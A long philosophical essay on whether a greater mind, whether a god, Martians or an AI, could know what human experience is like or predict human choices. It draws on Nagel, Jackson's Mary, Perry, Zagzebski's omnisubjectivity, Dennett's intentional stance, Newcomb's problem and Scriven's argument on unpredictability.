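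In this story the maker tests what it has made, as God does in the Book of Job, and the machine never learns why. The narrator calls Cron Job "interpretable", which raises the same puzzle as the Book of Job, because the Trust didn't need the Adversary if it could read the machine's motives. Real developers have more reason to test their systems, since they can read only part of what goes on inside them. That limit also makes the comparison with God fail. The Trust, answering from the "bitwind", boasts of having powered and cooled every circuit, but someone can do all that without knowing what the circuits compute. The comparison also fails because Job is clearly in pain, and we don't know whether a machine like this would feel anything.

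The Trust restores Cron Job to favour for a little over two and a half hours and then replaces it with a successor, much as new children replace Job's dead ones. In a mock afterword, Suchow reports a theory that one of Cron Job's descendants wrote the tale, using human words because it knew them best. Most of the machine's lament comes from the Book of Job. The Trust accuses it of parroting words without knowledge, and we can't tell from the words alone whether that is true.

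## Could a greater mind know what it is like to be human?

A machine, an angel, or a healthy reader with little imagination could use every word of Job's laments correctly without having any idea how his boils felt. They would all lack phenomenal knowledge of his pain. Similarly, a mind that knew every fact about Ruth, including her reasons and her whole history, might not know what her grief was like.

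### Bats and Martians

Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, counts a creature as conscious exactly when there is "something that it is like to be that organism". He chose bats because, as mammals, they almost certainly have experiences, yet many of them perceive the world very differently from us, by shrieking and listening for the echoes. A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects by mouth and hanging upside down in an attic. Nagel says this shows only what it would be like for *that person* to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

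We imagine new experiences by adding to, subtracting from and recombining the ones we have had. If none of them is like sonar, we can't imagine perceiving by sonar this way. Nagel thinks that learning more neurology won't help either, because a scientific description is meant to be understandable from any point of view, while an experience belongs to a particular one. He grants that we can believe bats feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger, but he thinks we can't conceive of the specific character of these feelings.

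Nagel then puts humans in the bat's place. The structure of Martians' minds might prevent them from conceiving of what it is like to be us. If they concluded that there is nothing precise that it is like to be human, we would know they were wrong, because we know what it is like. Even intelligent Martians could fail in this way. Nagel imagines a Martian scientist who has no understanding of vision but fully understands the rainbow as a physical phenomenon. Such a scientist might predict when Ruth will cry, and explain every muscle involved, without suspecting that he had left anything out.

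Nagel thinks one creature can grasp another's experience if the two are similar enough for it to take up the other's point of view. He doesn't say that Martians must fail to understand human experience, and he suggests that blind people who detect nearby objects by clicking or tapping a cane might partly understand what it is like to be a bat. His view is the like-knows-like principle restricted to knowledge of experience.

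### What Mary learns

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson devised the best-known case of someone who knows all the physical facts and still seems to lack something. In it, a woman named Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Black-and-white books and television have taught her every physical fact, including everything about light, eyes and the brains of people who see colours. Then she leaves and sees something red. Jackson argued in the 1980s that she learns at that moment what it is like to see red. Since she already knew every physical fact, he concluded that some facts are not physical. He later rejected the argument, but philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with it.

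Mary already has a greater mind than ours when it comes to colour, since no human knows more than a fraction of what she knows about it. If Jackson's argument works, a being that knew the position of every particle in Ruth's body might still not know how her grief feels.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that nobody can really imagine knowing every physical fact, so our impression that Mary would be missing something is very weak evidence. In his version, her captors try to fool her with a blue banana, but she spots the trick at once because she has worked out how each colour would affect her. This shows that she could name the colour when she saw it, but it is less clear that she knew beforehand how it would look. Green (2026), in *Omnisubjectivity, counteractuals, and relating perfectly to subjectivity*, remarks that perfect deductive reasoning would not help Mary find out what red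 looks like, just as the greatest conceivable screwdriver would still be a poor tool for doing one's taxes.

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis accepted that Mary gains something when she leaves the room but denied that it is a fact. In their view, knowing what it is like to see red consists of abilities, chiefly the abilities to imagine, remember and recognise it. Similarly, someone can know every fact about bicycles without being able to ride one. One difficulty for this view is that some people cannot picture colours in their minds, yet they surely know what red looks like while they are looking at a tomato.

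If Nemirow and Lewis are right, a mind that knew every physical fact about us would not be missing any facts, but it might lack certain abilities, such as being able to imagine Ruth's shame at her own relief. Ruth might consider this failing no less serious than ignorance, but it would be easier to correct. Lewis thought that having an experience is only the usual way to acquire these abilities, and that sufficiently precise brain surgery could in principle give them to someone who had never had the experience. A greater mind that could alter itself might therefore become able to imagine grief without having lost anyone.

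John Perry, another American philosopher, gave a third reply, which Keller (2025) mentions in *On Omnisubjectivity*. Perry thinks Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. He had already described something similar that happened to him in a supermarket.

### The trail of sugar

Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap. Eventually Perry realised that the torn sack was in his own cart.

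At that moment Perry gained *first-person knowledge*, which is knowledge that the knower expresses with "I". It seems to differ from knowing that John Perry is making a mess. Keller imagines a supermarket loudspeaker announcement that John Perry is the messy shopper. If Perry had forgotten his own name because of amnesia, he could believe the announcement and still keep looking for the culprit. He would stop and fix the sack only when he thought "I am making a mess".

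Patrick Grim used cases like this to argue that nobody is omniscient. An omniscient being would have to know everything that anyone knows. Perry knows something that he expresses by saying "I am making a mess", and nobody else can know it, because nobody else can use "I" to refer to Perry. A god could know that Perry is making a mess, but that is only what the loudspeaker announced.

Perry's own account avoids this conclusion by separating what someone believes from the state in which they believe it. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, and anyone can be in the state that goes with the words "I am making a mess", as shoppers are when they notice their own torn sacks. But only Perry can believe that Perry is making a mess by being in that state. So there is no extra fact that only Perry knows, although he knows that he is making a mess in a way that nobody else can.

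Stephan Torre also defended omniscience, by distinguishing two senses in which someone else can know what Perry knows. He used Lewis's theory that to have a first-person belief is to ascribe a property to oneself. In one sense, another person shares Perry's knowledge by ascribing the same property to herself, so she would have to be making a mess too. In the other sense, she shares it by ascribing that property to Perry. A god who is not making a mess can still share Perry's knowledge in the second sense, and Torre argued that omniscience requires no more.

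Keller gives another reason why it wouldn't matter if a god lacked Perry's first-person knowledge. Perry's knowledge was incomplete before he caught on because "I am the messy shopper" was true of him and he didn't know it. The sentence isn't true of God, so God's knowledge isn't incomplete without it. Similarly, a man who knows that a meeting starts at ten but doesn't know that it is now ten will miss the meeting, which can't happen to a timeless God. The prisoner in the cellar who didn't know that the sun had risen was missing something because he was there that morning.

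A guard watching Perry on the supermarket's cameras knows he is spilling the sugar before he knows it himself, and she knows he hasn't noticed. When he stops and turns the sack over, she can tell what he has just realised. It is hard to name a fact about the spill or Perry's beliefs that she has missed. But she may not know how it felt to find out in front of a queue of people, which is again phenomenal knowledge.

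### Perfect empathy

Linda Zagzebski argues in *Omnisubjectivity* (2008) that a god who knows everything must know what changes in Mary when she sees red and in Perry when he catches on, whether or not either of them learns a new fact. She argues that the only way to tell such states apart is to adopt them, at least in imagination. Keller objects that he can tell Perry's two states apart just from having read Perry's paper. That seems right for Perry's beliefs, but nobody learns the difference between red and grey by reading about it.

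To explain how a god could adopt our states, Zagzebski starts from human empathy. Her example, which comes from the philosopher Julinna Oxley, is very close to Ruth's case. A woman's mother has died after a difficult relationship, and a friend who gets on well with her own mother empathises with her. If the grieving woman is Ruth, the five features that Zagzebski finds in empathy are these:

1. The friend acquires an emotion like Ruth's.
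2. She takes the fact that Ruth feels it as a reason to feel it herself. People in a panicking crowd catch fear from one another without attending to anyone in particular, and that is not empathy.
3. She takes on Ruth's perspective. She imagines being Ruth, with Ruth's mother and the quarrel about the house, and not how she would feel if her own mother died.
4. She has motives of her own for doing this, such as affection for Ruth or a wish to understand her.
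5. She is aware that her emotion represents Ruth's, and it would lose its point if Ruth stopped grieving.

The friend therefore has a double perspective. She imagines being Ruth and feels grief as Ruth does, while still knowing that she is not Ruth. Calypso failed to do this with Odysseus because she imagined herself in his place but kept her own wishes.

Zagzebski extends this account to a god in two steps. *Total empathy* covers all of a person's conscious states, including sensations, beliefs, moods and choices as well as emotions. *Perfect total empathy* copies all of these states completely and accurately, in both quality and strength. A being with perfect total empathy towards every conscious creature would have *omnisubjectivity*, a complete and accurate grasp of every conscious state from its subject's own perspective. In a review of Zagzebski's 2023 book *Omnisubjectivity*, Renz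 describes this as knowing from the inside without being on the inside. Such a being would know what it is like to be you, your dog or a bat.

Zagzebski argues that a god could copy Perry's thoughts without concluding that he himself had spilled the sugar, because copying a judgement, unlike copying an emotion, doesn't involve having it. Nobody can empathise with surprise without feeling surprise, but a detective can think her way through a suspect's false belief without sharing it. So a god can copy the judgement "I made a mess" just as Perry makes it, without judging that anyone made a mess. Zagzebski concedes that if Grim is right, there is still a proposition that this god doesn't know. But he knows what it is like to know it, and she thinks this makes his knowledge more perfect than the usual definition of omniscience requires.

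### Despair at second hand

The double perspective keeps the empathiser from confusing herself with someone else, but it may also make her copy inaccurate. Someone in despair sees no way out, and no point of view from which things look better. The empathiser always has another point of view, because she knows that her despair is a copy. McIntosh (2015), in a review of Zagzebski's 2013 book *Omnisubjectivity*, argues more generally that a copy fails to copy the original in any respect in which they differ, yet if they don't differ at all, it is hard to see how the copy is not the very same state.

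Zagzebski could say that the knowledge that the state is a copy belongs to the empathiser's own perspective and doesn't change the copied state. This works for a toothache, which hurts as much, or nearly as much, in a busy mind as in an empty one. It works less well for despair, which is so bad partly because it fills the mind. A god who copied Ruth's worst night while remaining perfectly happy would feel despair alongside everything else, while Ruth felt only despair. Zagzebski (2026), in *Divine Consciousness of Human Consciousness*, says something similar about hatred. When Cain hates Abel in Genesis, the hatred may take up his whole consciousness, whereas God is in touch with Cain's hatred and Eve's love at once, and also loves Abel infinitely.

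A greater mind could perhaps shut out everything except a human's despair for a while. It would then really despair, and afterwards remember the despair as people who have recovered from severe depression remember theirs, as something that seemed endless but ended. So it might have an exact copy of the despair, or know all along that it was only a copy, but probably not both.

Boredom raises a related problem about time. In *Omnisubjectivity*, Hasker (2025) discusses Zagzebski's suggestion that a timeless God could grasp what a long wait is like, just as a reader can take in hours of a character's experience in seconds. Hasker replies that this works only for indirect knowledge. A film of a diver can run fast or slow, but anyone watching the dive itself has to watch for as long as it lasts. So if God grasps our boredom directly, God must be in time. For a mind that is merely very fast, the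 comparison with a reader seems to fit better. Such a mind might run through Ruth's sleepless night in a second, and if it copied her sense of how slowly the hours passed, the night could seem as long to it as it did to her.

### Nothing to be afraid of

In 1978 David Blumenfeld argued that no being could be both all-powerful and all-knowing, because such a being could not understand fear. To be afraid, one must believe one is in danger. An all-powerful being that knows its own power can't believe this, so it has never been afraid. Blumenfeld also held that nobody fully understands fear without having felt it, so this being does not know everything. One could argue in the same way that a being who knows everything can't understand ignorance.

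One reply is that someone can have the feeling of fear without believing in any danger. Visitors to a tall tower know its glass floor will hold them, but their legs still shake. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Zagzebski quotes, says God shares our feeling of fear but is not afraid, because God knows what is going to happen. Zagzebski doubts that a feeling can be separated from its object so easily. The object of Cain's hatred is part of the hatred, so if God shares the whole state, it is hard to deny that God hates Abel. By the same reasoning, a god who shared a patient's fear of an operation would seem to be afraid of the operation.

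Other replies deny that one has to have felt fear to know what it is like. Zagzebski (2025), in *Replies to Comments on Omnisubjectivity*, finds some support for this in a story by Tim Mawson, in which Mary comes into existence with false memories of a colourful life. She has never seen red, but she seems to know what it looks like. Keller points out that someone who has seen a red cube and a blue sphere can imagine a blue cube. As David Hume observed, we can probably also imagine a missing shade of blue from the shades next to it. Keller calls this ability phenomenal intuition and suggests that, although ours can fill only small gaps, a god's might fill very large ones. He doesn't claim to know how much experience a god would need to start from, or whether seeing black and white would be enough to imagine everything in between.

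Yujin Nagasawa has a different defence, which McIntosh describes. If God necessarily lacks the power to know how our experiences feel, this counts no more against omniscience than being unable to make a stone too heavy for God to lift counts against omnipotence. The defence may justify calling God omniscient, but God would still not know what a frightened person's fear feels like.

In 2008 Zagzebski thought that copying an emotion meant having it. By 2025 she held that even a perfectly empathetic grasp of a person's fear "is not fear", though she added that she might change her mind. On the newer view, God can grasp spite and hatred without having them. Memory offers this view some support, since Mawson remarks that recalling yesterday's headache does not set back one's recovery. But on the older view, the copy was accurate because it felt the same as the original emotion. If it does not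 feel the same, Zagzebski needs another explanation of how it captures what fear is like.

A mind greater than ours could understand our ignorance more easily than our fear. Audiences who know who Oedipus's parents are can follow his inquiry step by step and see why each wrong conclusion looks right to him. A mind that knew everything could do the same, because it could represent a person's mistaken judgement without making that judgement itself. But it might not grasp the anxiety of not knowing, which Odysseus felt for years while Athena was sure that he would get home.

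Blumenfeld's objection applies only to a being with no limits. An alien that could die, or a machine that people could switch off, might have something to fear and would certainly be ignorant of many things. In this respect it would be better placed to know us than a perfect god, just as any mortal knew more about strife than Empedocles' god of pure love.

### A god's kind of access

Zagzebski says that someone who accurately imagines another person's feeling knows it only if the accuracy is not luck, which requires evidence or a reliable method. People rely on what others say and do, and on having felt similar things themselves, and they often get it wrong. Zagzebski accepts the classical view that God knows our states directly, without inferring or representing anything. According to Hasker, if God knew our experiences only through a representation, there would be a gap between the representation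 and the experience, and God could not know what was in it.

Because of this requirement, Zagzebski has gradually moved away from empathy. In her 2026 paper, she argues that a copy in God's imagination is not the creature's own state, and that if God perceives the state, the creature becomes an object God is looking at. She tentatively suggests that God and the creature are a joint subject of every conscious state the creature has, though she is not yet willing to endorse this conclusion. Her model is the philosopher Max Scheler's description of two parents at their child's funeral who share a single state of grief. If her suggestion is correct, it offers little to any mind but a god's. An alien could conceivably copy Ruth's grief, but it has no general way to share people's conscious states because, unlike Zagzebski's God, it is not present in everything that exists.

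Green keeps God and the creature separate. He describes a five-year-old who falls off a trampoline and breaks her arm. Her father sees it happen, and her mother hears about it on the phone and imagines it. The father is in more direct contact with the child's pain than the mother is, but the child is in more direct contact with it than either parent. Green thinks that God perceives our states as the father does, but without having to rely on outward signs. Green also thinks that God understands these states by introspection, because everything we feel is an imperfect reflection of something in God's own life.

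Without that theology, a mind that perceived our states would need experiences of its own to match them with. The father can see how much it hurts partly because he has been hurt himself. A greater mind that was not a god would therefore have to learn our feelings in roughly the way people do, though perhaps with much better evidence. It might scan Ruth's brain, build a copy of her state, and check the copy's predictions against what she said next. If two copies could pass every such test and still feel different, the mind could not tell which one felt as Ruth did. But humans are in that position with one another too, and if phenomenal knowledge required direct access, nobody would ever have known how a friend felt.

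### People who never existed

If a god learns what we feel by imagining it, he can presumably do the same for people who never exist. Zagzebski at first denied this, suggesting in 2008 that there is no such thing as what chocolate would taste like to someone who will never live. She later decided that there is, because those people would have had experiences if God had created them, and God should know what he is choosing between.

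Green thinks the new view has the awkward consequence that a person's actual feelings play no part in God's knowledge of them, since God would know just as well how their life would feel if they didn't exist. Zagzebski had noticed the problem herself and asked, in a passage Green quotes, "Am I on the same level as a nonexistent being?" She answers that God loves only real people, but this concerns God's attitude to us, not what he knows. In Green's own account, God perceives real people and has only ideas of nonexistent ones, but he misses nothing as a result because nonexistent people have no feelings to perceive.

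The same difference matters for minds that are not gods. A greater mind might work out in perfect detail how a daughter with Ruth's history would feel, without knowing whether such a daughter existed. It would know a possible grief, much as Avicenna's God, on one reading, knows an eclipse without knowing that it is happening. To know Ruth's actual grief, it would need some contact with her.

### Learning by living

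Christians answer Job's question about eyes of flesh by saying that God became human in Jesus. According to the Letter to the Hebrews (4:15), Jesus can sympathise with human weakness because he was "in all points tempted like as we are, yet without sin". On the most straightforward reading, God learned what human life is like by living as a human.

Living one human life might not teach God enough. Keller argues that if God could learn only from experience, living as a carpenter from Nazareth would give him a limited grasp of other human lives and almost none of a bat's. He would have to become every conscious creature in turn. If Jesus was "without sin", he also never felt envy or spite, which many people feel often. He wept for a dead friend, but he could not have felt relief at his mother's death, as Ruth did, because in John's gospel Mary is standing by the cross when he dies.

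In an article on the Trinity and the Incarnation, Zagzebski denies that God learned anything by becoming human. She thinks it would be odd if God had to become human to be omniscient, so God must always have known what temptation and a limited point of view are like. In her view, the Incarnation instead taught us something, since we have no other way of finding out what God knows. She disagrees with an earlier article by Adam Green, who held that God gained direct experience of a limited human perspective. The verse in Hebrews seems to fit Green's view better, because it gives Jesus's temptations as the reason he can sympathise.

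Zagzebski compares the Incarnation to a human who loves dogs so much that she becomes one, without ceasing to be human or to be the same person. To have a real dog's life, she would have to block out her human disgust at some of the things dogs do. If she blocked out too little, she would learn only what it is like to be a human living as a dog. A god living as a man has the same problem, and despair is the hardest case, because a god knows how things will end. In Mark 15:34, Jesus asks from the cross why God has forsaken him. If he meant it, at that moment he did not have the wider view that makes despair so hard for a god to feel.

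### Minds with no experience

In the same article, Zagzebski writes, "Only a being with subjectivity can grasp the subjectivity of others." She uses "subjectivity" to mean consciousness as its subject experiences it, and she infers that God must be conscious. If she is right, a mind with no experience could never know what it is like to be human, however intelligent it was. This is plausible because, on nearly every account above, one mind knows how another feels by having, remembering or imagining something that feels similar. Even the Mary with false memories does this, but a mind without experience could not.

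Someone who agreed with Nemirow and Lewis might hesitate to deny that a machine with no experience could know what grief is like, because it could have some of the relevant abilities. For example, it could recognise grief in a voice and distinguish it from tiredness. But it would also have to be able to imagine grief, and it is doubtful that a process without consciousness would count as imagining how something feels.

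If an AI has no experience, it is like the doctor who has never lost anyone, except that it can't expect to lose anyone later. It could still know facts about Ruth, predict what she will do and explain her reasons. It probably wouldn't repeat the Martians' mistake of thinking there is nothing it is like to be human, because it would have learned from the writing of people who constantly mention their feelings. It would know that grief feels like something the way people blind from birth know that red looks like something.

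If an AI has experience unlike ours, its position is more like Nagel's when he tried to imagine being a bat, and how much it can understand depends on what it has in common with us. An AI with states that it wants to end might understand that much about pain. If it had never had a body, hunger and exhaustion would probably be harder to understand. It could also mistake its own experience for ours, which a mind without experience could not do. It might learn the word "grief" from us, apply the word to some state of its own, perhaps one that occurs when a conversation ends, and conclude that it knew how Ruth felt. Its state might be nothing like hers, and neither of them might ever discover the mistake, because both would use the word in the same sentences.

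It may also be impossible to settle whether an AI has any experience. If so, and if Zagzebski is right, nobody can settle whether it knows what it is like to be us. Its descriptions of grief would be poor evidence, because it learned to describe grief from people who had felt it and might write the same words whether or not it felt grief itself. High empathy ratings from the people who talk to it would show that its replies are good, but a mind that felt nothing might also write good replies.

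Ruth could still check much of what an AI told her about herself. If it told her why she had refused to speak at the funeral, she could compare its answer with her own reasons. But if it said it knew how refusing had felt, she would have much less evidence for that than if a friend said so, because she knows her friend has a body like hers and grew up with a mother too.

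## Could it predict us without understanding us?

Ruth's neighbour could predict that she would not answer the telephone on Sundays without knowing why. A greater mind might predict everything Ruth does without ever learning that she has reasons for any of it.

### Two predictors

The most famous predictor of this kind is the intellect now known as Laplace's demon. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described it in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (translated 1902), which grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795. It makes its predictions from the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant. Laplace wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for such an intelligence, and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. Astronomers had predicted when Halley's comet would return, and he thought they gave us a feeble idea of this intelligence. He also thought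 that a molecule of air moves as regularly as a planet, and seems different only because we know less about it.

Laplace meant this to cover people too. He said that even the freest will cannot act without a motive that determines it. But he gives his intelligence only forces and positions. If Ruth's motives consist of these, the intelligence has a full record of her motives without understanding them, like a man who can copy every character of a letter but can't read the language.

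The American philosopher Robert Nozick described a different predictor in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). There are two closed boxes, and you may take both or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if a being has predicted that you will take only that box, and nothing if it has predicted that you will take both. The being has often predicted your choices and those of people like you, and as far as you know it has never been wrong. Philosophers mostly argue about which boxes to take. Nozick doesn't settle how the being makes its predictions, though he suggests that it might come from a planet with more advanced science.

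The being may not need to know much about you. Nozick says only that you have "enormous confidence" in it, but *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) gives it a success rate of 90 percent for use in calculations. If nine people in ten took only the second box, a being that always predicted that choice would be right 90 percent of the time without looking at anyone. To do better, it would have to tell people apart, but it might use something unrelated to their reasons, such as their handwriting. A long record with no mistakes would be hard to explain this way. But even a being that achieved such a record by scanning people's brains and calculating what their bodies would do might not know why any of them chose as they did.

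### A telephone call and a bottle of wine

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. When we take the *physical stance*, we work from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. When we take the *design stance*, we assume that the thing will work as designed, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. When we take the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and we predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

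Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in quantity by the intentional stance really does have beliefs and desires, and that having them is nothing more than being predictable in this way. Nozick objected by imagining Martians so much cleverer than us that they can predict everything we do by physics alone, as an engineer can explain a thermostat without saying that it wants the room warmer. They have no need to think of us as believing anything. So it might seem that we have beliefs only relative to observers who are not clever enough to predict us any other way.

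Dennett replies that these Martians would be missing something. Suppose they predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move and his vocal cords will vibrate as he orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. He or someone else could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern. Similarly, someone doesn't understand a car engine if they don't realise that a different kind of spark plug would have done the same job.

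He then imagines a Martian and an Earthling competing to predict what will happen after a telephone call. The Earthling hears Mrs. Gardner ask the caller whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, then tell him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts this too, but only after calculating an enormous number of events, including the braking that prevents a collision at an intersection five miles away. The Earthling knows nothing of these events, so his success looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how he knew that the man who got out to buy the bottle would get back into the car.

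Nagel's Martians do not know what it is like to be us, while Dennett's do not know that the man calling Mrs. Gardner wants to bring his boss to dinner, which any of her neighbours would understand.

### Is the pattern only a convenience?

In *True Believers*, Dennett says that we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but whether it would succeed if we took it is an objective fact. It would be a fact about Mrs. Gardner's kitchen even if everyone who looked in were a Martian. This counts against the objection that the Earthling uses beliefs and desires only because he can't do the physics. Dennett was discouraging a reading that his earlier paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) had made plausible by saying that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it.

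This seems right, but it doesn't show that the Martians must miss the fact. If a road is closed, the caller will go another way, and if one shop has no wine, he will try another. A Martian could calculate each case separately, but after a few thousand it would surely notice that the car nearly always arrives with a bottle in it, and begin to wonder what the cases had in common. So a mind with enough computing power to follow all the particles might also see the pattern.

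Dennett concedes most of this. He admits a flaw in his story: the Martian makes a wager with the Earthling, so he must already think that the Earthling wants to win. Dennett suggests that the Earthling could disguise himself as a Martian and hope that the Martians were too prejudiced to suspect that humans also had beliefs. The Martians must have the idea of a belief, since they make theories and communicate, and must think of themselves as doing so. They have only failed to apply the idea to us. So a greater mind could predict us without understanding us, but being greater wouldn't stop it from understanding us.

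*Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a short note written before Dennett's paper appeared in print, defends the pattern more modestly. It argues that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that we can destroy them unfairly by demanding a definition that works in every possible state of the world. A Martian used to exact physics might demand such a definition, find that nobody could give one, and conclude that there was nothing to know.

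### How rational does it think we are?

To use the intentional stance, a greater mind would need to know what matters to us. Dennett's rule is to assume that people believe the truths that their experience has made available to them and that are relevant to their interests. You could easily find out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers in the room around you, but you probably don't know it, because you don't care. One of Shanahan's splitting and merging creatures, which had never had anything like a mother, might suppose that Ruth had paid as little attention to the date in March as to such a ratio.

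False beliefs take more explaining than true ones. Dennett says they usually grow out of true beliefs, as when a man believes there is a snake on the next barstool because he really does seem to see one. Some are harder to explain. A man in a bar once telephoned a biologist Dennett knew to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds. When the biologist said no, the man said "Damn!" and hung up. Dennett thinks it would take quite a story to persuade us that the man really believed rabbits were birds.

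The stance also assumes that people are rational. Dennett advises starting from the assumption that they believe everything that follows from their beliefs and never contradict themselves, then lowering the standard as needed. A greater mind might not know how far to lower it. Dennett says that in a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, so we can ignore the rest. But a beginner often plays one of the moves we ignored. A very strong player who had forgotten what it was like to overlook things would be surprised by moves that another beginner would have expected.

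Some of what people do serves no purpose that we could work out in this way. When Ruth cries at the bank, she isn't trying to achieve anything. People can also be of two minds. Suppose Ruth says that she has forgiven her mother and also that she never will, and means both. Dennett holds that in such cases there may be no fact about exactly which she believes. If so, a greater mind that couldn't say whether Ruth had forgiven her mother would not be missing a fact about her. A friend who understood Ruth wouldn't choose between the two either, but would know that she was torn and what she was torn about.

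### The man who did the opposite

Even a predictor with none of these difficulties may fail if it tells people what it expects. Suppose Leo has either tea or coffee every morning and hates being predictable. Tea is worth 5 points to him, coffee is worth 2, and proving a forecaster wrong is worth an extra 4.

| The forecaster says | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Leo has |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5 | 2 | tea |
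| "You will have tea" | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | coffee |
| "You will have coffee" | 5 + 4 = 9 | 2 | tea |

Even if the forecaster knows this whole table, and so knows how Leo will respond to anything he says, he can't tell Leo a forecast that will come true. But if tea were worth 7 to Leo, he would have it even after hearing that he would, and the forecast would be correct. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls someone like Leo *contrapredictive*, which means roughly that he values surprising the forecaster more than the difference between his best and worst options.

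Most people are not like Leo, and many forecasts still come true after they are announced. Athena told Odysseus that he would test his wife, and he had no wish to prove her wrong. Sometimes a forecaster can also allow for the effect of the announcement. Herbert Simon, the American social scientist, showed that a pollster can in principle publish an exact forecast of a vote that stays correct after voters read it. The pollster has to find a figure that will lead to the same result once it is published.

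Scriven objects that there may be no figure that stays correct once it is published. For example, 52 percent of voters might support a candidate, but 5 percent of all voters would desert her if a poll said she would win. If the pollster announces any figure above 50, she gets 47 percent, and if he announces 50 or less, she gets 52. Every figure he could publish is wrong. If only 1 percent would desert her, he could correctly announce 51.

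### MacKay's missing description

The British brain scientist Donald MacKay thought that the problem arises even for people with no contrary streak. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), a talk to a Christian audience, he supposes that a brain works entirely by physical laws and that a "super-scientist" can calculate what it will do next. The scientist writes down a description of your brain. If it covers only your breathing, he can allow for how reading it will excite you, and give you a description that turns out to be correct. But if it covers the part of your brain that will take in the description, believing it will change that part, so a description that was accurate before you believed it will be out of date afterwards.

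MacKay concludes that such a description may be useful to the scientist but does not count as true, because in his view nobody could be wrong to believe a truth. You would be right to believe instead that you have a decision to make and that nobody will make it if you don't. He thought Christianity required no more freedom than this, so believers had no reason to hope for gaps in the physics of the brain.

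This seems too strict a standard for truth. "Leo has no idea that we are planning a party for him" may be true, even though it would become false if Leo believed it. Someone else may still know a fact about you that you can't correctly believe. The limit MacKay found applies only to what we can know about ourselves, so it doesn't restrict what a greater mind can know about us.

A questioner at the talk, Major C. W. Hume, came close to this point. He imagined a physiologist who calculates that a man told he will choose porridge will choose prunes "out of cussedness". The physiologist tells the man he will choose porridge, but privately predicts prunes. MacKay answered that the physiologist's belief would lose its validity if he offered it to the man. That is true, but the physiologist keeps his prediction to himself, and it is correct.

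### Working out the secret

Scriven thought that keeping the forecast secret would not always be enough, because sometimes the forecaster cannot make one. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," he writes. Suppose Leo knows everything the forecaster knows about him and can do the same calculations before eleven o'clock. If that information implied that Leo would have tea, he would work this out and have coffee, so the information would have implied something false. It must therefore either contain a mistake or imply nothing about what Leo will drink.

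The forecaster can't get round this by predicting the opposite of whatever he first concluded. As Lewis and Richardson explain in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), however often he reverses himself, he must end with some final prediction, and Leo will work out what it is.

Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's proof assumes, without saying so, that the forecaster and Leo can both do enough calculation to finish. If the forecaster doesn't finish, his failure shows only that he ran out of time. Leo, who wants to defy the prediction, has to finish too, or he won't know what to defy. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. The forecaster has to predict the result of Leo's thinking, while Leo has to reproduce the forecaster's thinking, including the part about Leo. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that both can do enough, and they think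 the strange conclusion this assumption leads to is a good reason to reject it.

The assumption is easy to miss because something very similar is true. For any particular Leo, there could be a forecaster able to do enough calculation to predict him, and for any particular forecaster, there could be a Leo able to do enough to escape prediction. It doesn't follow that there could be a pair in which each did enough to defeat the other. Giving Leo unlimited time doesn't help, because a forecaster could have unlimited time too, and then they might both go on calculating for ever.

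Leo has until eleven to finish his calculation. If he hasn't finished by then, he has to choose some other way, perhaps by having the tea he prefers, and a greater mind with far more computing power could have foreseen that. On Scriven's argument, Leo's knowledge protects him from prediction however powerful the forecaster is, but if Lewis and Richardson are right, a sufficiently powerful forecaster could predict him even though he knew everything it knew.

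Leo could also toss a coin. Scriven points out that this reduces anyone's chance of predicting him to one in two, or to one in *n* if he has *n* options. Laplace's intelligence could calculate how the coin would land, so Leo would need something truly random to escape its prediction, and many physicists think quantum events are truly random. But he would then be letting something other than his own reasons choose his drink.

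### Why it helps to be unreadable

In Nozick's problem, the second box is closed, and its contents depend on what the being predicted. If that box were made of glass, a contrary person could prove the being wrong every time by taking both boxes when he saw the million dollars and only the second when he saw it was empty, though he would give up $1,000 by taking the empty box. Closing the box prevents this, because his choice can't depend on the prediction unless he can work out what it was.

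So the predictor has an advantage if we can't read it. Scriven says that someone who predicts by a mysterious skill can succeed only as long as the skill stays mysterious. He draws the same conclusion about God, who can know what we will do only by keeping us from knowing what he knows or by taking away our capacity to defy him. Wolpert's theorem about Alice and Bob also implied that we could not fully know a mind that could infallibly infer our answers, but it did not depend on anyone wanting to be contrary.

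The advantage is hard to keep if the predictor acts on its forecasts. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who turns down a driver with a terrible record. The agent hasn't announced a forecast, but the driver can see that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully and prove him wrong. Scriven advises anyone with secret knowledge of an opponent to save it until there is a great deal to gain, since using it will reveal it. A greater mind could keep predicting us correctly forever if it never acted on its predictions. But if it used them to set our insurance premiums, we would slowly learn what it expected, unless its decisions were too complicated for us to infer the forecasts behind them.

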